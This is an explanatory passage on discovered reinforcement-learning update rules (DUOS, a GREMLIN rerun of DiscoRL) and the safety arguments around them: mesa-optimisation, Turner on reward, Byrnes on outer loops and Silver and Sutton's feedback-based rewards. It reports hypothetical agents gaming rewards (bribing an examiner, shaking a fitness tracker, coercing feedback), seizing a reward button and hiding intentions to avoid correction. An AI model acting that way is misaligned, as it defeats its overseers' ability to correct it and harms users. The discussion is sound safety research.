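*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DUOS, a method that includes other learners in the discovery process from the start. It is for games in which the players' interests partly conflict. In the paper's iterated prisoner's dilemma, two players each earn 3 per round if both cooperate, but if only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. Two ordinary learners often end up defecting against each other. Opponent shaping means choosing one's own updates to influence what the other player learns.

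In this game, a DUOS agent's policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each combination of moves in the previous round. After every match, a recurrent network takes as input how often each situation occurred, what both players did and the agent's payoffs, and outputs a change in the log-odds of cooperating in each situation. Like DiscoRL's meta-network, it is separate from the policy it trains. It does not receive the opponent's payoffs, policy or learning rule.

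The outer objective is the agent's return over a lifetime of 100 matches. A weighting favours early success, so that a policy from the first ten updates counts about 16 times as much as one from the last fifty. The outer loop doesn't differentiate through either player's learning, because gradients through two coupled learners can explode. It instead adds random noise to the changes that the rule proposes and follows

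(G − b) ∇η log p(ỹ)

where ỹ is a noisy change, p(ỹ) is its probability under the rule, G is the weighted value of the policies that followed, and b is the average of G in three other lifetimes that started from the same policies. If a noisy change led to a better lifetime than usual, the rule becomes more likely to propose it. The estimator resembles evolution strategies, with the noise added to the rule's outputs instead of its weights.

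During the first stage of discovery, the agent faced an ordinary learner in 40% of lifetimes, a copy of itself in another 40%, and players that nearly always made the same move in the remaining 20%. Six later rounds added opponents trained to exploit the rule. Lee and colleagues then ran tournaments in five games between DUOS and earlier shaping methods, some of which can observe an opponent's policy or parameters. DUOS ranked first both in average score across the games and in score against copies of itself.

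The second ranking needs a qualification because, when the agent played a copy of itself during discovery, the outer loop credited both with the average of their returns. A player that defects against a cooperating copy then receives a credit of 2.5, less than the 3 for mutual cooperation. The outer objective therefore directly favoured cooperation between copies, so their cooperation isn't evidence that cooperation emerges from maximising one's own return.

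Four of the five games have only two actions and five situations, so the rule can output a separate change for each situation. It is not yet known whether the method can discover a rule for image-based agents with partners.

### Discovery on random games

The conditions of discovery can change as well as the conditions of testing, as they did in GREMLIN, the small rerun of DiscoRL's procedure by Gaspard in November 2026. Each of its 16 random games has a state of 32 numbers, four actions and episodes of 128 steps. A fixed network with random weights computes the next state. The reward is

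r = −½ · [action differs from the anchor's] + ½ · f(next state)

where the anchor is a random network that picks one action in every state, and f is another random network with outputs between −1 and 1. An agent can therefore earn much of the reward by learning which action the anchor prefers, without planning ahead.

Most random games are too easy or impossible to learn, so Gaspard kept only those on which Double DQN agents, trained with a close relative of DQN, beat simple repeating patterns of actions. This selection may favour DQN in later comparisons. On the training games, the discovered rule closed 88% to 98% of the gap between random play and DQN, depending on the group of games. On four random games held out from discovery, it closed 96%.

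Performance varied much more on human-designed tasks. Gaspard trained five new agents per rule for 4 million steps on each of six such tasks.

| Task | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −498.7 | −227.1 | −97.2 | −82.5 |
| LunarLander | −184.6 | 47.4 | 93.7 | 188.2 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150.0 | 178.1 | 219.8 | 297.1 |
| Qbert | 160.8 | 281.9 | 873.6 | 409.0 |
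| Seaquest | 74.9 | 189.5 | 440.5 | 388.5 |

GREMLIN scored below DQN on every task and below Disco103 on every task except Breakout. In Acrobot, an agent must swing a jointed arm back and forth to build momentum, and its reward doesn't improve until the arm reaches the goal. Agents trained with GREMLIN almost never reached the goal in the first 500,000 steps, though four of the five had learned to by the end of training. GREMLIN was meta-trained on short games with a reward at every step, which probably gave the outer loop few chances to improve learning from delayed rewards.

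Disco103 beat DQN on only two of the six tasks, and on Breakout it was hardly better than the untrained rule, even though Breakout was one of the games used to discover it. The agents here were small networks that read the console's 128 bytes of memory instead of the screen, and they trained for a fraction of the usual time. All the learned rules used the same learning rate, 0.01. Luo had found that a much lower rate made Disco103 slower on the large version of Catch but raised its final score from 0.974 to 0.995. A frozen rule can therefore fail even on a game used to discover it, because the agent, its settings or the amount of training is different.

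The GREMLIN rule's results also varied widely between agents, which the averages don't show. On Space Invaders, three of its agents scored between 271 and 284, close to DQN's average, while the other two scored 19 and 34, far below agents trained with the untrained rule. One discovery run is too few to tell whether random games tend to produce unreliable rules or this run was unlucky.

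## Arguments about whether a discovered objective becomes the agent's goal

When an agent trained by a frozen rule scores badly in a new environment, it may have learned too little, or it may have learned to pursue something other than the score. In DeepSea, for example, Disco103's agents reliably learned to avoid small penalties and so missed the large reward. AI safety researchers have argued for years about how training objectives relate to the goals of trained systems. Most of those arguments concern hand-written rewards and losses, and some of them change when an outer loop produces the objective.

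### Base objectives and mesa-objectives

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimiser if it searches through options, such as plans, for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because it doesn't search through options. A learning algorithm is an optimiser because it searches through possible network weights. The paper calls this algorithm the base optimiser and its criterion the base objective. If the trained network also searches, for instance by planning, it is a mesa-optimiser, and the criterion it uses to rank options is the mesa-objective.

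The two objectives can agree throughout training and differ afterwards, as they would for the robot that learned to head for green doors.

A discovered rule adds a level of training, because the outer loop shapes the rule and the rule then trains the agent. Hubinger and colleagues explicitly set aside learned optimisers of this kind. DiscoRL's meta-network was designed to be part of a learning algorithm, whereas in mesa-optimisation, search appears inside a model because it helps with some other task. Hubinger and colleagues consider recurrent agents such as RL² the closest existing work to mesa-optimisation, since these agents' learning procedure is inside the policy network.

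This difference makes a discovered rule easier to monitor than a mesa-objective. A mesa-objective would be somewhere in the agent's weights, and researchers might not know it existed. A discovered rule's targets pass through a known point in the program, so a researcher can log them all. Some of the log would be readable. For example, a target of 80% for walking means the rule is pushing the robot towards walking 80% of the time, and a monitor could compare that push with the returns that followed. The targets for y and z would be 600 numbers each, with no agreed meaning, so the monitor could notice that the rule had started to reinforce a bad action but might not be able to explain why.

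The term "base objective" is also hard to apply here. Hubinger and colleagues say that in reinforcement learning it is generally the expected return. But once a DiscoRL rule is frozen, the outer loop's score no longer affects training. The agent's weights are updated using targets that depend on its own predictions and on the rule's memory, and these updates need not follow the gradient of any loss. The rule may not correspond to any fixed function for ranking agents.

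When the inner objective is an ordinary reward function, it might be undesirable for the agent's goal to match it perfectly. LIRPG's outer loop could reduce the robot's total reward for the coin to 0, although the coin is worth 1 to the designer. Hubinger and colleagues use "inner alignment" to mean making the mesa-objective match the base objective. If the base objective is the learned reward, an inner-aligned agent would place no value on the coin.

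It is not known whether any DiscoRL agent is a mesa-optimiser. The probes of Disco57 and the interventions on Disco103 tested for bootstrapping, predictions of events and the effects of memory, not for search inside the agent. Scores can't show whether an agent is a mesa-optimiser either, because the definition concerns a system's internal structure, and even an object that does no search, such as a brick, can behave as if it were optimising for something.

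### Rewards and targets as training signals

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that a well-trained agent usually won't want reward, though many people assume it will. Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led the robot to put the trash there, and those computations are about trash. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no particular motive to seize the button, because training never strengthened a desire for button presses.

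One objection is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward, so it should favour agents that seek reward. Turner replies that training selects equally for seeking anything that always accompanies reward. If the object that gives reward is the only red one, an agent that seeks red objects gets just as much reward as one that seeks reward.

Turner adds that a similar lesson applies to loss signals, and the targets of discovered rules are a particularly clear example. A target of 80% for walking specifies a change in the robot's policy. It isn't a quantity the robot could try to accumulate, and the policy doesn't receive it as an input.

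Learned rewards also fit this view. In Non-stationary ABC, the learned reward for the agent's preferred object turned negative a few episodes before the object lost its value. This misjudged the object's value at that point, but it made the agent start exploring in time. *How can reward be unnecessary as a ground-truth signal about alignment?* gives a similar example, in which a trainer rewards a dog for lifting its front paws slightly. The trainer doesn't care about slightly raised paws, but rewarding them helps the dog learn to stand on its hind legs. If Turner is right, a map of the learned reward shows what the outer loop learned to reinforce at each moment, and researchers would still have to study the agent to find out what it pursues.

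In a note added in 2023, Turner restricts the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as PPO, in which the agent acts without planning. DiscoRL agents are close to this case because they choose actions directly from a trained policy. The argument doesn't cover Sorg and colleagues' bird, which uses its reward function to plan each move and so does seek the novelty bonus.

Turner also accepts that some algorithms are guaranteed to find the policy that maximises reward, provided the agent tries every action in every state often enough. An agent trained with DQNReg that kept a separate prediction for each state and action would eventually act as if each step reduced its reward by 0.05. Agents with large networks in large environments never explore that thoroughly, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

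Agents that plan with a learned value function are an intermediate case. Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, points out that such an agent judges a new plan by its value function, because the reward arrives only after the agent carries out the plan. Temporal-difference learning pulls the value function towards the reward, but the two can differ in situations the agent hasn't met. Byrnes compares this to people who refuse an addictive drug because of their learned values, even though their brain's reward system would respond strongly to it. A DiscoRL agent with a planner that ranked plans by y or z would make decisions using quantities that nobody can yet interpret.

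### How many bits an outer loop can supply

Hubinger and colleagues compare evolution to a base optimiser and the human brain to a mesa-optimiser. Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, argues that people won't develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) the way evolution produced the brain, with an outer loop doing most of the design work and leaving programmers with a learning algorithm they don't understand.

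Byrnes argues that automated search is best for algorithms that need little computation to run but are too complicated for people to write, such as image classifiers. Learning algorithms, by contrast, can take weeks to run on expensive computers, and they rest on a few general principles that people can discover. A system that had to learn about the world from scratch might need months for each trial, so an outer loop would receive only "dozens of bits" of information, enough to tune the settings of a human design but not to invent a new one.

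A commenter objected that Co-Reyes and colleagues' search had reinvented temporal-difference learning. Byrnes replied that, by his calculation, the loss function the search found contained at most 104 bits of information, enough to pick out one formula from about 2 × 10³¹, whereas people had written the rest of the agent, including its exploration, its store of past experience and its use of gradient descent. He estimated that this took thousands of lines of code. The researchers had also designed the search language to express existing algorithms, so temporal-difference learning was available from the start.

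The search evaluated about 20,000 losses, and picking the best of 20,000 random formulas supplies only about 14 bits of information. Evolution can accumulate more because it builds on earlier winners, but each evaluation still requires a training run.

### Testing the bits argument on DiscoRL

Byrnes wrote in 2021 that attempts to learn a learning algorithm from scratch had not, as far as Byrnes knew, produced state-of-the-art results. Oh and colleagues have since achieved such results on Atari with Disco57, whose meta-network started with random weights.

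Even at one bit per parameter, Disco103's roughly 754,000 parameters would hold about 7,000 times as much information as the Co-Reyes loss. This probably exaggerates the difference, because a large network can compute something simple. If someone could replace Disco103 with a short formula, as Lu and colleagues did with LPO, Byrnes's argument would look much stronger. But such compression doesn't always work, and Goldie and colleagues failed to do it with OPEN.

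DiscoRL obtained so much information by computing meta-gradients before lifetimes ended. Evolution strategies get one score from a complete lifetime, whereas a meta-gradient gives a number for every parameter after only 20 updates. But most of this information concerned what helps an agent within those 20 updates, so information about a rule's effects over a whole lifetime was still scarce, as Byrnes's argument would predict.

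People also supplied much of DiscoRL's structure, including its value function, its distance measure and backpropagation. The structure alone wasn't enough, since an untrained rule did much worse than Disco103 on most of Gaspard's tasks. But the search did depend on that structure, as the discovery run without a value function showed.

Byrnes suggests that an outer loop has done the main design work if programmers look at the result and have no idea why it learns anything at all. DiscoRL only partly meets this test. Researchers know that the agent learns by moving its outputs towards targets that depend on rewards and later predictions. They don't know what the predictions y and z mean or why they improve the policy. The outer loop did more than tune a few settings, but the opaque component it added is part of an algorithm that people broadly understand.

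Byrnes's second argument is about efficiency. A network built from matrix multiplications could learn to imitate a sorting program, but would run far more slowly than ordinary sorting code. Byrnes expects a similar slowdown for an opaque learning algorithm, perhaps of several orders of magnitude. A commenter expected well under a factor of ten, because designers can choose a network that suits their hardware. Disco57 needed less computing time than MuZero, so the slowdown can't have been prohibitive there. But this is a weak test, because most of a DiscoRL agent's computation happens in conventional networks that people designed.

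The same commenter agreed that progress in meta-learning had been disappointing. They thought this justified raising the estimated compute for a fully automated approach from about 10²⁸ operations to 10³³, but not ruling the approach out. Others pointed out that GPT-3 could learn from examples in its prompt using a procedure that nobody had written. Byrnes replied that this kind of learning was too limited to make an AGI on its own, because GPT-3 couldn't keep adding to its knowledge without further training.

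### User feedback as the outer objective

So far, the outer objective has been a score from a game or simulator. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) suggest using feedback from people. Silver also co-developed the 2018 meta-gradient method and DiscoRL.

They expect future agents to learn mostly from their own experience, over long periods, using rewards based on measurable events. They prefer such rewards to a person's judgement of a proposed action because an agent trained on that judgement can't discover strategies that the person underrates. But no single measurement represents what every user wants, so they propose having a neural network compute the reward from the agent's interactions with the user and the environment. For a user who wants to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user's satisfaction would then be used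 to adjust the network.

Let w be the weights of the reward network, π_w the policy an agent learns from that reward, and F the user's feedback. The outer loop looks for

max_w E[F(π_w)]

This is Singh and colleagues' optimal reward problem, with user feedback in place of the designer's score. In a footnote, Silver and Sutton describe the adaptive part as an intrinsic reward that serves one overall objective, user feedback.

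Under the proposal, a reward only has to work until the next correction, so it need not be safe to maximise forever. If the fitness agent pushes its user too hard, the user complains and the outer loop puts less weight on steps. A small amount of human feedback could therefore direct a large amount of automatic learning. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver applies the idea to the thought experiment of an AI that turns the world into paperclips. He says the system would detect people's distress and change its reward before it had made too many paperclips. He adds that much research is still needed and doesn't claim to have the answers.

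### Byrnes's reply

Byrnes imagines the proposal as an outer loop that sets the weights on 100 measured signals, but acknowledges that Silver and Sutton may not mean exactly this. Byrnes calls the set of possible rewards "a 100-dimensional snake pit". If every combination of weights would lead a very capable agent to behave dangerously, the outer loop can't avoid the danger by choosing well between them.

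The outcome depends on whether the set contains a good reward, and Byrnes argues from examples that it doesn't. An agent rewarded for steps on a fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. One rewarded for its user's Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner. Adding the user's feedback to the reward gives the agent an incentive to force the user to give good feedback. A neural network can represent far more rewards than 100 weights can, so the snake-pit argument doesn't prove that none of those rewards is good. But Silver and Sutton haven't shown that a good one exists or that the outer loop would find it.

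Correcting mistakes as they appear is more promising for weak agents than for strong ones. Developers already train an agent, see what goes wrong and change the reward. Byrnes expects this to keep working until an agent can plan well enough to treat the correction as an obstacle and avoid it, for example by hiding its intentions. The experiments on learned rewards provide no evidence about this stage, because their agents could not change how the outer loop calculated the score.

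Some commenters on the essay question whether such a stage would arrive before developers had solved the problem. One notes that reinforcement learning's greatest successes, such as AlphaZero, came in games where cheating the reward was hardly possible. In other domains, an automated researcher might learn to write papers that look good but are wrong. Developers would then have to fix faulty rewards before making further progress, and the same fixes might help with alignment.

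Byrnes answers with a reward button, which the user presses only after checking that a project has really succeeded, for instance by finding the money in a bank account. The agent could become very capable this way without anyone having solved alignment, and the method would work until the agent could seize the button. Byrnes doesn't think the button would produce good alignment research, because people can't reliably tell when that research has succeeded. The commenter thinks that in many fields checking a solution is much easier than finding one, and that waiting for a person to check would lose most of the benefit of automation. Much of their disagreement comes from these different views about checking.

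Another commenter suggests that reinforcement learning may instead give an agent a collection of "pulls and aversions" that it doesn't fully understand. This resembles Turner's view, and it weakens the snake-pit argument, which depends on a capable agent doing whatever maximises its reward. But Turner's argument is weakest for agents that plan over long periods using a model of the world, which is the kind Silver and Sutton want.

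### How rewarding a means can defeat the end

In Byrnes's examples, agents exploit badly measured goals. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that a reward can also fail because it gives some credit for a useful intermediate step.

The example has three states: a common state with reward 0, an instrumental goal with reward −1, and a terminal goal with a large positive reward M. From the common state, the "move" action succeeds with a small probability ε, so the agent usually waits there for a long time. At the instrumental goal, the agent can stay indefinitely or move on to the terminal goal, which sends it back to the common state.

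With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, a full cycle lasts 17 steps on average, 15 of them in the common state, and earns 20 − 1 = 19. The best policy therefore averages 19/17, or about 1.12 per step. The worst policy stays at the instrumental goal and averages −1.

Suppose the agent instead learns from a reward that gives 2 rather than −1 for the instrumental goal. A cycle then earns 22 over 17 steps, or about 1.29 per step, but staying at the instrumental goal earns 2 per step. The policy that maximises the new reward is therefore the worst one under the true reward. Any reward above 1.25 for the instrumental goal has this effect, even though the terminal goal is worth 20.

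Marklund and colleagues state the result more generally. Let r be the true reward and V* the value function of the best policy. A reward r̂ conflates the two to degree β if, apart from a change of scale and a constant, it equals

(1 − β)r + βV*

In the example, a β of about 0.13 is enough to make the agent stay at the instrumental goal. The paper proves that for any fixed positive degree of conflation, a large enough M and a small enough ε make the worst policy optimal.

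Such rewards can arise when researchers infer them from people's choices. A person may choose vegetables over ice cream for their health, but a standard reward-learning method infers that they like the taste. The paper proves that this method can recover V* instead of r, even with unlimited data, if people choose between single steps based on what they expect to happen afterward.

The failure occurs only if high-reward states are hard to revisit and some easily revisited states have high value but below-average reward. The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, as used in an earlier study of rewards learned from human feedback, meets both conditions. The agent has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, and the game ends when it completes the level. The trained agent stayed at the top of the ladder, where the learned reward was high. Another example, a hypothetical one, is an AI therapist that keeps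 asking a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute at a time, because a cured patient would stop coming.

The theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues say their definition is probably too strict for real learned rewards. They expect similar failures in more complex environments but leave the general proof to future work.

### What carries over to rewards written by an outer loop

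Marklund and colleagues make one direct connection to outer loops, citing Singh and colleagues' work as showing that evolved rewards often include instrumental goals because these goals speed up learning. They don't apply their theorems to meta-gradients or discovered rules, so the rest of the comparison is an inference.

An outer loop tests each reward by training agents on it and measuring their true return, a safeguard that learning from human choices lacks. If agents learned to stay at the instrumental goal during discovery, the outer score would fall to −1 per step, and the outer loop would tend to lower the reward there.

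But the safeguard works only if the trap exists during discovery. Suppose agents can't stay at the instrumental goal. A reward of 2 for reaching it is harmless, and may help because it arrives one step before the 20. The outer loop could keep this reward and still get the best possible score of 1.12. If a new environment then lets agents stay, the same reward favours the policy that scores −1. Short lifetimes could also hide the trap if they ended before agents had learned to exploit it.

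Even then, an agent might not learn to maximise the flawed reward. The theorems concern the policy that does so, and a policy-gradient agent with limited exploration may never find it. Turner gives another reason for doubt, arguing that a reward can teach an agent to head for the terminal goal without making it value the reward itself.

The comparison is weaker for DiscoRL, whose rules output targets rather than rewards. A DiscoRL agent can't repeatedly collect a target policy, so it has no direct equivalent of waiting at the instrumental goal. A rule could still reinforce a step that used to lead to reward and no longer does, but this would be a fault in its updates, and the theorems don't show when it would happen.

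Silver and Sutton's proposal could bring the original problem back, because the outer score would come from people. Users of a fitness agent might report satisfaction when their step count rises because they expect to become healthier. The outer loop would then evaluate the reward partly by step count, which is only a means to health, so it would be a weaker safeguard. Silver and Sutton's emphasis on consequences would help where users can report an outcome directly, such as whether a cake tasted good. It would help less with goals like long-term health, whose outcomes may take years to appear.
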